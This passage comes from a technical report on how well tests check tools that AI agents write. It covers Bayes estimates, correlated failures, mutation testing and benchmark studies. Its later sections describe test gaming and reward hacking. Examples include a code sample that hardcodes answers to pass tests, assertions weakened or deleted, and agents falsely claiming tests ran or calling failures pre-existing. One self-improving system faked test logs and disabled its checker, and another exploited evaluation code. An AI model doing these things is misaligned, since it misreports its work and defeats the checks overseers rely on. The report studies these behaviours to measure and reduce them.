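Only the known answer exposes the problem, and only because this delivery was so close to the deadline. Both versions would pass a test on three past orders that arrived after two, five and 30 working days.

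Under Cai and colleagues' rule, the model couldn't change `<=` to `<` after the failure. It could change the call to start counting on 8 December, the day after the order, which gives 10. The test would then pass, and the cheaper model would get a worked example with the adjusted start date. Another agent that knew only the signature would probably call the function with the order date and conclude that the delivery was late.

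### Checking what a tool changed

`count_working_days` returns a number and changes nothing, but many tools book rooms, cancel orders or update customer records. A booking tool might return "confirmed" without storing a booking, and a test that checked only the returned text would pass.

Yu, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *CrossEnv*, test the stored data too. CrossEnv builds simulated services, such as flight and hotel booking, for training agents. A coding agent writes any tools that a service lacks, and the tests depend on what each tool is for:

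- A tool that reads data must return the right information and leave the data unchanged.
- A tool that creates, updates or deletes a record must make the intended change, and a later query must confirm it.
- A tool must also handle invalid inputs and conflicting operations properly.

If a tool fails, the coding agent corrects the code and the testing starts again.

Checks of this kind avoid part of the oracle problem because the starting data are known. If a database holds 40 bookings and a tool adds one, a later search should find 41, and the original 40 should be unchanged. But if the tool also calculates a price for the new booking, someone has to supply the correct price for the test. For a tool that only calculates, such as `count_working_days`, inspecting the stored data adds almost nothing, so comparing its output with three known answers would be a stronger check.

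A confirming query can also hide an error. Suppose the booking tool swaps the day and the month, storing 7 December as 12 July, and the search tool swaps them back. The search would return the right date, but any other program that read the database would get the wrong one. This could easily happen if the same coding agent wrote both tools. A simulated service may also be simpler than the real one. Yu and colleagues say their simulations may leave out noisy responses, changing interfaces and complex business rules.

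Automatic checks can cover far more tools than people could test by hand. The Huawei Cloud Post-Training Team's *AgentOmnia* (2026) contains 255,375 tools in 5,018 simulated environments. One of its checks is whether a tool call changes the environment's data correctly.

CrossEnv then uses its tools to build training tasks, each with rules that decide whether an agent has completed it. Yu and colleagues also test these rules by constructing failed attempts, for example by leaving out an operation or entering a wrong value, and checking that the rules reject them. Without this step, a rule that accepted every attempt could go unnoticed.

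### Tests that the author never sees

The agents that train on CrossEnv see their instructions and the results of their own actions, but not the rules used to judge them. Hidden tests do the same for code. Someone other than the tool's author writes the tests, and the author can't see them while writing or repairing the tool, so the author can't fit the code to the expected values. If the author misunderstands what the tool should do, the tests are also less likely to contain the same mistake.

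CodeT selected a program using only tests that the model had generated. Chen and colleagues then used the benchmark's own tests to check whether the program was correct. They removed the sample inputs and outputs that came with many of the problem descriptions, so that the model would not see any of the real tests. Wölflein and colleagues also used hidden tests to judge ToolMaker's 15 tools.

The number of hidden tests varies widely. Among the benchmarks that Chen and colleagues used, MBPP, a collection of short Python problems, has an average of about three tests per problem, while HumanEval has eight and CodeContests has 204. A program that fails only in unusual cases could easily pass three tests.

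Even many hidden tests can miss a fault if they are all similar. Using the scheduling tool that GPT-4 had made, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 each answered all 240 of Cai and colleagues' test questions correctly. The questions all came from one template, and none exposed the problem with adjacent free slots.

Hidden tests are also hard to obtain outside research. Chen and colleagues developed CodeT partly because they thought it unrealistic to expect users to supply tests for every problem. When an agent writes a tool during a task, nobody has written tests for it, because nobody knew it would exist. The agent usually has to rely on one of the weaker checks, even if the published results for that system come from hidden tests.

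## How much a passed test says about correctness

Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability after new evidence, shows how much a pass on an agent's own tests should raise anyone's confidence in a tool:

P(correct | pass) = p·a / (p·a + (1 − p)·b)

Here *p* is the share of the model's tools that are correct, *a* is the chance that a correct tool passes, and *b* is the chance that a wrong tool passes. A wrong tool that passes is a false accept, and a correct tool that fails is a false reject.

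Suppose a model writes 1,000 tools, of which 700 are correct, and a correct tool passes its tests 90% of the time. Then 630 correct tools pass. If 40% of the 300 wrong tools also pass, that adds 120, so 84% of the 750 accepted tools are correct. If stricter tests let through only 10% of the wrong tools, 30 would pass, and the share of accepted tools that are correct would rise to 95%.

Without any tests, 70% of the tools would be correct. A pass raises that figure by 14 percentage points in the first case and 25 in the second. The gain depends on the ratio of *a* to *b*. If a trial run like VADAR's passes every tool, *a* and *b* are both 1 and the figure stays at 70%.

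A passed test is also weaker evidence of correctness when the task is harder. If the model gets only 30% of its tools right, a tool that passes the weaker tests (*a* = 0.9, *b* = 0.4) has a 49% chance of being correct, but the user sees the same passing result as on an easier task.

Nobody knows these three numbers for a tool that an agent has just written. A developer can estimate them by having people check a sample of earlier tools, as long as the sample includes tools that failed.

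### Why more tests from the same author stop helping

Adding tests can lower *b*. If a wrong tool has a 40% chance of passing each test, and the tests miss faults independently, it has a 6.4% chance of passing three. But when the code and the tests share a mistake, as with the end date in `count_working_days`, more tests from the same model would probably repeat it.

Suppose half of the wrong tools rest on a misreading that the tests share. Those tools pass however many tests the model writes. The others still have a 40% chance of passing each test, so after *n* tests:

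b = 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4ⁿ

The table gives the chance that an accepted tool is correct, with *p* at 0.7 and *a* at 0.9 throughout.

| Number of tests | No shared misreadings | Half of the wrong tools share the tests' misreading |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 75% |
| 3 | 97% | 80% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 81% |

However many tests the model adds, *b* cannot fall below 0.5, so the result cannot exceed about 81%. The limit would be only 82% even if every correct tool passed.

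### Programs that fail on the same inputs

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a voting system uses the answer that most of the programs give. The calculated gain in reliability assumes that the programs fail independently. Some supporters also argued that engineers could test two programs by comparing their outputs, without having to work out the correct output when the two matched.

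Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification and were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Before the main evaluation, each had to pass 200 random tests. Every program got a different set, so that the tests would not filter out the same faults from all of them.

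They then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a carefully tested reference program. Six programs never failed, and the other 21 were right more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed on the same input much more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and on some inputs eight failed together.

Knight and Leveson had suspected that people working separately would make the same mistakes, for example in handling boundary conditions. The end date in `count_working_days` is a boundary condition. When Knight and Leveson asked the students which parts of the problem had been hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar.

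Some supporters of N-version programming disputed the experiment. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their critics had made inaccurate statements about the work.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. They combined five agent systems, 23 models (including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4) and three programming languages to produce 69 programs. Of these, 48 passed all 200 acceptance tests and were then run on the million random inputs.

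At least two programs failed together on 429 of those inputs, whereas independent failures would have produced about 115 such cases. The failures came from a small number of bugs that recurred across agents and languages. Ron and colleagues traced many of them to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

Voting still reduced the average failure rate, from 387 inputs in a million for a single program to 131 for a group of three that decided by majority. Of the 17,296 possible groups, 11,844 never failed. So the other 5,452 failed on an average of about 416 inputs in a million, slightly more than the average single program. Voting removed an error only when no more than one member of the group made it.

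All 48 programs had passed 200 tests with known correct answers, which is more than most synthesised tools are given. A program that fails on 387 inputs in a million would pass 200 random tests about 93% of the time, so tests can easily miss rare faults even when the expected answers are right.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) extends the question to twelve models and 224 problems. It attributes the students' shared failures to ambiguous specifications, common design strategies and similar ways of reasoning. Code and tests that one model writes from the same description share all three, so they probably have more mistakes in common than programs from different companies' models do, although Ron and colleagues did not measure this.

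### Correct tools that fail

Adding tests can also reduce *a*. Suppose a model writes ten tests, and each has a 95% chance of containing the right expected output. If the errors are independent, all ten are right about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). In the other 40% of cases, a correct tool fails at least one test.

With *a* at 0.6 and *b* at 0.1, the 1,000 tools from the earlier example would divide like this:

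| | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| 700 correct tools | 420 | 280 |
| 300 wrong tools | 30 | 270 |

An accepted tool is still 93% likely to be correct. But 280 of the 550 rejected tools are also correct, so when a tool fails, the fault is slightly more likely to be in a test than in the tool. An agent that discards every failed tool would lose 40% of its correct tools, and one that tries to repair them may break code that worked.

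Chen, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation*, measured how often this happens. They gave four models that were current in 2024 short, self-contained Python problems, each about the size of a single tool. For each problem, the model read a description and wrote a program and ten tests. If the program failed any test, the model revised it, up to twice. The researchers then checked the final program with separate hidden tests.

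Chen, Tao and colleagues counted a model's test set as valid only if all of its expected outputs were correct. The table shows how many test sets were valid on HumanEval. It also shows how many problems each model solved at its first attempt, after two rounds of repair with its own tests, and after two rounds with correct tests. In both kinds of repair, the model received the details of any failed test.

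| Model | Valid test sets | Solved at first attempt | After repair with own tests | After repair with correct tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59% | 87.8% | 85.4% | 92.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57% | 89.0% | 79.3% | 94.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 49% | 73.8% | 67.1% | 81.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 45% | 81.7% | 75.6% | 84.1% |

All four models could repair programs when the tests were right, but they all made programs worse when they relied on tests they had written themselves. In one case, GPT-4o wrote a correct program and a test that expected 1 where the right answer was 4. After the program failed the test, GPT-4o rewrote the program incorrectly.

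GPT-4o's individual expected outputs were right about 90% of the time. If its errors had been independent, only 34% of its ten-test sets would have been valid, but 59% were. The errors must therefore have clustered in certain problems, presumably those that were hard for GPT-4o or that it misinterpreted. When GPT-4o wrote 20 tests per problem instead of ten, the share of valid sets fell to 48%, partly because the extra tests covered more difficult cases.

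Repair worked better on LiveCodeBench, which collects harder problems from programming competitions. When GPT-4o was told only that its program had failed, without details of which test or why, one round of repair raised its score from 33.1% to 41.1% on medium problems and from 46.0% to 49.3% overall. The other three models' overall scores stayed the same or fell, mainly because they did worse on easy problems.

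The starting accuracy explains much of the difference. Suppose a correct program fails the model's tests 40% of the time and a wrong one fails 80% of the time. If 90% of the programs are correct, as on easy problems, 82% of the failures are false alarms. If only 30% are correct, 18% of the failures are false alarms, and most repairs start from a wrong program. A stronger model starts with more correct programs, so its tests have to improve too or repair will do more harm.

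Chen, Tao and colleagues also tried omitting the expected outputs. They ran the program on the test inputs and showed the model how the program's variables changed at each step, so that it could look for mistakes in the logic. This raised all four models' overall scores on LiveCodeBench after two rounds, but by less than two points each. On the extended version of MBPP, Llama 3's score fell from 71.2% to 69.6%.

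### Finding a bug and knowing the right answer

A useful test needs an input that exposes the fault and an expected output that is right. *Learning to Generate Unit Tests for Automated Debugging* (Prasad, Stengel-Eskin et al., 2025) found that models often produce one without the other. In the paper's example, a function should return the next palindrome (a number that reads the same backwards) above a given number, but a faulty version works only for multiples of ten. A test that expects 121 for the input 120 is correct, but the faulty version passes it. The input 123 exposes the fault, provided the test expects the right answer, 131.

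Prasad and colleagues asked models to write tests for 170 programs with subtle faults, each of which passed between 50% and 95% of its existing tests. In one setup, the model saw only the task description. In the other, it also saw the faulty program and had to find an input that would break it.

| Model and method | Input exposes the fault | Expected output is right | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, description only | 26% | 57% | 14% |
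| Qwen2.5 7B, with the faulty program | 40% | 41% | 15% |
| GPT-4o, description only | 24% | 57% | 17% |
| GPT-4o, with the faulty program | 55% | 60% | 33% |

When the smaller model was given the program, it found more inputs that broke it, but its expected outputs became less accurate, so its tests barely improved overall. Inputs that break a program tend to be unusual cases, where the right answer is also harder to work out. GPT-4o avoided that trade-off, but only 33% of its tests had both an input that broke the program and the right expected output, the same share as for DeepSeek-V3.

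Prasad and colleagues developed a training method, UTGen, to improve both abilities together. It raised the combined rate of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model from 29% to 35%. All these models are now old, and stronger ones probably do better on programs this short.

### What current agents' tests predict

*FEATUREARC* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten recent agents in October 2026, including ones built on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Each agent worked through 73 tasks from real software projects. In each task, the agent built a feature in two to ten stages, adding to its own earlier code. At each stage it received written requirements and the exact names and signatures to use. Hidden tests checked the new behaviour, but the agent never learned the results.

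In 73.8% of all stages, the last test the agent ran passed. The table shows how often the code then passed the hidden tests.

| Stages | Passed the hidden tests |
|---|---|
| All stages | 50.4% |
| Agent's last test passed | 52.7% |
| Agent's last test failed | 45.2% |
| Last test passed, and the previous stage was correct | 71.3% |
| Last test passed, and the previous stage was wrong | 24.5% |

By these figures, a correct stage ended on a passed test about 77% of the time (*a*), and a wrong one about 70% of the time (*b*). These rates are so close that a pass is only weak evidence that a stage is correct.

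Agents may both write better code and pass more tests on easy stages, which could distort this comparison. Wang, Wu and colleagues therefore compared agents on the same stage of the same task, in the 161 cases where some agents' last test passed and others' failed. The code passed the hidden tests 52.9% of the time when the last test had passed and 47.9% when it had failed.

Agents also tended to stop once their tests passed. If an agent keeps changing a wrong program until it passes, the final pass partly reflects the repeated attempts, and *b* goes up. In 321 of the 367 stages where the last test failed, the agent said the failure was unrelated or had existed before. It had checked this by running the same test on the code it started from in only 23 of those 321 stages.

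Code often failed the hidden tests even when the agent's own tests covered every acceptance criterion. Stages passed the hidden tests 54.9% of the time when the agent's tests covered all of the criteria, and 42.1% of the time when they covered only some. In 239 stages, the agent started from sound code, tested every criterion and passed its own tests, but still failed the hidden ones. Just over half of these failures came from wrong logic or a misread specification.

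Wang, Wu and colleagues examined 60 of these stages to check whether the agents could have known what the hidden tests required. The information was available in all 60, but the agent's code and its own tests had both missed it. In 34 stages, the specification stated the behaviour that the agent got wrong. In another 12 the behaviour followed from the specifications, and in the remaining 14 it followed from the existing code.

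FeatureArc covers whole software features, and a typical stage changes about 426 lines of code. A synthesised tool is often a single function with no earlier stages to inherit errors from, so the 71.3% after a correct stage is probably a closer guide than the 52.7% overall. The shared misreadings, however, could occur in a tool of any size. Also, the last test an agent ran was not always one it had written for the new behaviour.

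### Whether writing tests improves the code

Even if passing a test is weak evidence that code is correct, the test could help an agent while it works. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) looked for this effect in 5,000 agent runs. It compared six models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 reported problems from open-source Python projects.

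The models differed widely in how often they wrote tests, with little relation to how many problems they solved:

| Model | Runs with a new test file | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.6% | 74.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.4% | 71.8% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.6% | 63.4% |

Chen, Peng and colleagues then changed the instructions for four of the models. When they told GPT-5.2 to write test files, it did so in nearly every run and solved 359 problems, the same number as before. It solved 27 problems it had previously failed and failed 27 it had previously solved. Gemini 3 Pro, which they also told to write tests, solved five fewer. When they told the other two models not to write tests, Kimi K2 Thinking solved 13 fewer problems and DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner solved nine fewer. None of these differences was statistically significant. Kimi used about half as much input text without the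 tests.

Many of the test files mostly printed values instead of checking them. In its successful runs that included test files, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an average of 20 statements that printed a value and five assertions that checked one. Printing a value can help a model understand what the code does, but it won't detect a wrong answer later.

The experiment can't rule out a modest benefit from tests. Each model attempted each problem only once per set of instructions, and the results for Kimi are compatible with a true loss of up to 6.4 percentage points. Agents that wrote no test files could still run the project's existing tests or try out code directly. An agent that skipped writing tests for a new tool would have fewer other ways to check it.

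### Whether the tests run the new code

A test can detect a fault only if it runs the faulty code. Coverage is the share of code lines that a set of tests runs. In *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (July 2026), Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues measured coverage for pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared project. They collected 4,882 Python and Java pull requests from five coding agents, most of them in Python.

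Of the pull requests that changed program code, 49.6% also added or changed tests. For 64 such pull requests in Java and 605 in Python, Dipongkor and colleagues ran the project's tests with and without the agent's contribution. The agent's tests increased coverage of its new code in only 35.9% of the Java cases and 22.5% of the Python ones. In Java, the existing tests often already covered every changed line. In Python, agents usually added tests, but those tests ran other code.

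Error handling had the weakest test coverage. Tests did not run 81% of the new Python lines in blocks that catch errors, or 86% of the Java lines, although the Java figure comes from only 43 lines. The bad repair to `count_working_days`, which caught an error and returned 0, would be in such a block, and a test that used dates in the right format would never run it.

These measurements cover only accepted changes in projects that Dipongkor and colleagues could build and run. The Java projects among them were smaller than usual.

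A test with high coverage can still miss bugs. The original `test_full_week` runs every line of `count_working_days`, but it passes whether or not the function counts the end date.

### Planted bugs and the agent's own bugs

Mutation testing checks whether tests detect bugs planted in working code. A program makes small changes to the code, such as replacing `<=` with `<`, and runs the tests on each altered copy. The mutation score is the share of planted bugs that make at least one test fail. The table shows five planted bugs in `count_working_days` and whether the two original tests detect them.

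| Planted bug | Result for Monday to Sunday | Detected? |
|---|---|---|
| `count = 0` becomes `count = 1` | 6 | yes |
| `< 5` becomes `<= 5` | 6 | yes |
| `count += 1` becomes `count -= 1` | −5 | yes |
| `days=1` becomes `days=2` | 3 | yes |
| `day <= end` becomes `day < end` | 5 | no |

The mutation score is four out of five, or 0.8. Adding the assertion that Monday to Friday gives 5 would detect the last bug and raise the score to 1. But in the supplier example, the user wanted the version with `<`, so the improved tests would accept the wrong tool and reject the right one. Mutation testing treats the existing code as correct, so it can't show whether the expected answers match what the user wanted.

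In *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests?*, Pasternak, Langley and colleagues (2026) used this method in November 2026 on 240 open-source projects in Python, C++ and Rust. They removed the human-written tests and had three agents write new ones.

| Author of the tests | Mutation score, all projects | Mutation score, Python | Average number of tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 299 |
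| Cursor with Grok 4.6 | 0.78 | 0.84 | 162 |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.72 | 0.79 | 47 |
| Human developers | 0.63 | 0.71 | 263 |

All three agents beat the human developers on average, though their lead shrank on larger projects, where Codex only matched the humans. Some of the tests checked nothing useful. When Pasternak and colleagues replaced the functions with versions that did nothing, 13.5% of Claude Code's tests still passed, and so did 10.7% of the human developers' tests.

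The agents wrote tests for existing projects whose human-written tests had all passed, so they could run the code and copy its output as the expected answer. The author of a new tool has no such tested code to rely on. If the code is wrong, copying its output makes the mistake the expected answer. In 11% of 675 further runs with Codex, the finished tests contained an expected answer that preserved an error or had become too weak to check the behaviour. In some of these runs, the agent had recognised that the behaviour was wrong. Pasternak and colleagues analysed only Codex's reasoning, so the rate for other agents may differ.

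The agents' tests missed between 18% and 28% of planted bugs. In FeatureArc, about 70% of wrong stages ended on a passed test. Differences in models and tasks may explain part of the gap. But an agent's own bugs often come from misunderstanding the task, and its tests repeat the misunderstanding. Planted bugs are mechanical changes, so they don't depend on how the agent understood the task.

In the example at the start of this section, an accepted tool would be 92% likely to be correct if *b* were 0.18, but only 75% likely if *b* were 0.70, which is just five percentage points higher than with no tests. A developer who estimated *b* from planted bugs could therefore trust the agent's tools far too much.

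## When the model makes tests pass without doing the job

Most of the faulty tools described so far were failed attempts at the task. The model misinterpreted part of it and often wrote tests with the same error. In test gaming, a model makes the tests pass by some means other than doing the task. Researchers usually class this as reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score in a way its designers didn't intend.

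A wrong tool can pass all its tests because the model gamed them or because it made an honest mistake, and the test results alone don't show which happened. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) separates the two by the purpose of the code. Its instructions for a model that labels code edits define a hack as code meant to pass the tests without a correct general implementation, and exempt an ordinary implementation, "even if wrong or incomplete". *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) uses the agent's actions instead. An agent that edits a test against instructions has gamed it, even if its final code is correct. The agent may read the test files, as long as it doesn't copy the answers into its code. Actions are easier to establish than purposes, but this definition counts some correct solutions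 as gamed.

### What test gaming looks like

The two original tests for `count_working_days` expect 5 for a week that starts on 7 December 2026 and 0 for a weekend. This version passes both:

```python
def count_working_days(start: date, end: date) -> int:
    if start == date(2026, 12, 7):
        return 5
    return 0
```

The function returns the expected answers for the tested inputs and ignores the end date. For an order placed on 8 December and delivered three months later, it returns 0, so an agent that called it would conclude the supplier delivered on time. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), from the Qwen Team, calls this visible-test overfitting.

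A model can write a function that passes the tests without doing the job even when it isn't trying to cheat. GPT-3.5 Turbo probably did this in Cai and colleagues' experiments when it couldn't find a general method.

A model can weaken the test instead of fitting the code to it. If it replaces `== 5` with `>= 0`, a function that always returns 0 will pass. It can also delete the test or mark it to be skipped. *The Verification Horizon* classifies these changes as tampering with the test oracle.

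Swallowing an exception means catching an error and carrying on as if nothing had happened, as the bad repair did when it returned 0 for dates given as text. A test that checks only whether the tool finishes will pass. Programmers often have good reasons to catch errors, so a swallowed exception is hard to tell from normal code.

An agent can also report that all tests passed when it never ran them. This requires no code changes and misleads anyone who reads only the agent's summary.

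### Why models do it

Users and developers often tell an agent to keep working until the tests pass. If the agent can't do the task, or if a test is wrong, gaming the tests may be the only way to follow that instruction.

Reinforcement learning can strengthen the habit. When the reward depends on passing tests, a model gets the same reward for gaming them as for doing the job, so training makes both more likely. *Steering RL Training* describes an experiment in which a Qwen model solved programming problems and could overwrite the function that tested its code. It learned to overwrite the function within about 80 to 100 training steps, and did so 79% of the time in evaluation. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) also found that using reinforcement learning to train models to reason substantially increased gaming.

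Developers try to remove such loopholes but miss some. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, describes some computer-use training tasks that opened on a login screen without supplying a password. The model earned rewards for guessing one, and Anthropic then found that its models also guessed passwords in other computer tasks. Its audit found that around half of its computer-use environments either encouraged hacking or left an accessible way to do it. Anthropic withdrew those environments from future training until it could improve them. The computer-use tasks did not involve writing tools, but a loophole in a coding task would have the same effect on training.

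Loopholes are common in coding tasks too. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, audited 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks for agents that work on the command line. Frontier models given only the task description could game 323 of them, or 16%.

An agent that writes both the tool and its tests can make a wrong tool pass by changing only its own files. It can choose easy inputs, write loose assertions or drop a test that fails. A rule against editing tests would be hard to apply, because generated tests are often wrong, and an edit that corrects a test looks the same as one that hides a fault in the tool. The more often an agent weakens its tests, the higher *b*, the share of wrong tools that pass.

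### Tests that no honest solution can pass

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) built *ImpossibleBench* to measure gaming without judging a model's intent. They changed tests to contradict the task description, and told models to give the description priority and not to modify the tests. A model could therefore pass only by breaking one of those instructions.

Each task has two versions. In the one-off version, a single expected answer is wrong. For `count_working_days`, `test_full_week` might expect 6 instead of 5. The conflicting version keeps the correct test and adds one that contradicts it, so the same week must give both 5 and 6.

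The benchmark uses 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, which involve whole software projects, and 103 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, which each ask for one function. Zhong and colleagues ran the known correct solution to each project task against the altered tests and discarded the task if the solution still passed. They couldn't check the LiveCodeBench problems this way because they had no standard solutions for them. The models could read and edit the test files in the project tasks, and they received feedback after failed submissions.

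GPT-5 gamed the tests on 76% of the one-off project tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones. On the conflicting tasks, Claude Opus 4.1 gamed the tests 50% of the time and o3 49%, while the average for all eight models was 38%. Stronger models generally gamed the tests more, although Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 did so less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7.

The models also gamed the tests in different ways. On the conflicting project tasks, the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mainly edited the tests, which accounted for more than 79% of their gamed passes. GPT-5 and o3 used a wider mix of methods, including code that recognised a particular test and code that gave different answers to the same call.

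Gaming was much rarer on the single-function problems, which are closer to the tools that agents write for themselves. GPT-5 gamed three of the 103 one-off versions (2.9%). But that rate depended on strict instructions, as the table shows. All the table's rates are for conflicting versions.

| Change | Tasks | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict instructions instead of loose ones | Single function | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
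| Strict instructions instead of loose ones | Single function | o3 | over 85% | 33% |
| Strict instructions instead of loose ones | Whole project | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Strict instructions instead of loose ones | Whole project | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
| An option to stop and ask for a human | Whole project | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| An option to stop and ask for a human | Whole project | o3 | 49% | 12% |
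| Several submissions instead of one | Whole project | Average of all models | 33% | 38% |

Even the loosest instructions told the models not to modify the tests. The strictest also told them to stop and explain if a test was flawed, rather than shape the code around it. The option to stop reduced gaming much less for Claude Opus 4.1 than for the two OpenAI models. Hiding the tests reduced gaming to almost nothing, but the models then did worse on the original, solvable tasks.

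Forbidding gaming has worked less well elsewhere. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reproduces 2025 results from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Reward hacking occurred in 80% of runs with the original prompt, and in the same share when "Please do not cheat" was added. The rate was 95% when the prompt asked the model to use only methods that the task's designer probably intended. ImpossibleBench's strict instructions may have worked better because they gave the model something else to do, although the tasks and models also differed.

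A pass on ImpossibleBench always means that the model broke an instruction, but its code may still be right. In one example, Claude Sonnet 3.7 found a test that wrongly required two references to the same Python class to be different. It reversed the assertion and explained why. The new assertion was correct, but the model should have stopped instead of editing the test. For an agent that writes its own tests, fixing a faulty one is part of the job. The Claude models' passes came mainly from edited tests, so their pass rates may overstate how often they would produce a wrong tool.

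### Two systems that got around their own checks

The Darwin Gödel Machine is a coding agent that improves itself by rewriting its own code. It keeps an archive of earlier versions, picks one, has it modify itself, and adds the result to the archive if it still works. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes a fault in which the model wrote text that looked like the output of a tool it had never called. Once, it wrote a false record showing that unit tests had run and passed. This record became part of the model's later input, and the model concluded from it that its changes had passed the tests.

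This may have been an error rather than an attempt to deceive, since a model can continue a transcript with a plausible test result as easily as with any other text. The researchers then asked the system to fix the fault and scored each new version with a function that detected invented tool calls. Some versions improved, but one earned a perfect score by disabling the records that the function relied on, against explicit instructions, which is closer to gaming.

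Sakana AI's AI CUDA Engineer writes kernels, which are small programs that run on graphics processors. It generates many versions of a kernel, then improves the fastest ones that pass a correctness check. Sakana AI at first reported kernels 10 to 100 times faster than the standard PyTorch code.

A reader then tested the kernels and discovered that the system had found a way to cheat. In a February 2025 statement, reposted in Scrapbox's *AI CUDA Engineer* (2025), Sakana AI said the system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" that let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases. According to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), outside analysis failed to verify the reported speed-ups.

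The model didn't need to plan any of this, because a search that keeps the fastest kernel will also keep one that bypassed the check by accident, and later versions will build on it. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* studied the same problem in thousands of runs with three frontier models, covering kernels and general algorithms. It compared the scores that agents can see with their results on a separate set of tasks, because an agent can raise the visible score while its code gets no better or gets worse.

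### Whether gaming has become rarer

Anthropic's measurements show a decline. The first two rows of the table come from its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, as summarised in hugobowne's *Reward Hacking*. The other rows come from the September card for Mythos 5.1 and cover training episodes.

| Measure | Earlier models | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Gaming on impossible coding problems | Claude Opus 4.6: 45.0% | Mythos Preview: 37.5% |
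| The same, with a prompt against hacking | Claude Opus 4.6: 37.5% | Mythos Preview: 20.0% |
| Cheating that earned a reward | Claude Opus 4.6 to Fable 5: 0.12–0.44% | Mythos 5.1: about 0.06% |
| Final report contradicted what the model did | Claude Opus 4.6: 0.59% | Mythos 5.1: 0.18% |

The 0.06% figure covers only part of what this section calls test gaming. For that measure, cheating means trying to obtain answers, reference solutions or hidden tests from outside the task's own materials. The four-line `count_working_days` would not count, because a model could write it from the tests it can see. Attempts were also far more common than successes. On the training tasks that Mythos 5.1 shared with other recent models, a classifier flagged attempts in roughly 20% to 28% of episodes, depending on the model, and Mythos 5.1 had the lowest rate. Rewarded cheating can therefore fall partly because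 tasks are harder to exploit. Anthropic cautions that each model trained on a different mix of tasks.

The last row comes closest to measuring false reports of tests. Most of the improvement on that measure came before Mythos 5.1, since other recent models were already between 0.16% and 0.30%.

Independent evaluations are less encouraging. METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to game about 80% of its runs on an early version of MirrorCode, a set of programming tasks. In June 2026, METR reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had run on its main software tasks in the same setup. The company Cursor used a model to review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software problems. The reviewing model judged that 63% of the successful attempts had retrieved a known solution. Copying a solution doesn't alter the tests, but it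 also lets a model pass them without doing the work.

Rogero concludes that the evidence is mixed on whether more capable models game more often. Cursor found that they generally do, except for GPT models, but more capable models gamed less on another benchmark, SpecBench. Rates also vary by developer. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* found gaming in every frontier model it tested, with the highest rates in Grok 4 and the lowest in Claude models. A model can behave well on standard tasks and start gaming on harder versions of them, so a lower rate on an old benchmark doesn't guarantee a lower rate on new work.

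In a September 2026 statement about security incidents involving its models, Anthropic said that reward hacking in reinforcement learning becomes harder to reduce as models advance.

### Ordinary use

A model given an impossible task can only break an instruction or fail, and training rewards passing. GPT-5's 76% rate on ImpossibleBench doesn't mean it would game 76% of ordinary tasks, because most users' requests are possible. If one request in 50 were impossible, and GPT-5 gamed 76% of those and no others, it would game about 1.5% of all requests.

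But models also game tasks they could solve honestly. *Hungry Hungry Reward Hackers and How We Catch Them* makes the same objection to ImpossibleBench, then reports that frontier models exploited the evaluation in realistic problems about making code faster. The *EvilGenie* benchmark (2025) also found explicit reward hacking by both OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code.

The best evidence on ordinary use comes from Transluce, a research organisation that examined transcripts of real coding sessions in August 2026. According to Rogero's review, Transluce found high rates of agents misreporting their success and weakening monitoring and review, and judged the behaviour flagrant or highly consequential in nearly 2% of sessions. This is far below the rates on impossible tasks, but frequent users could still expect to encounter it. The study counted more than test gaming, so the rate for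 gaming alone could be lower.

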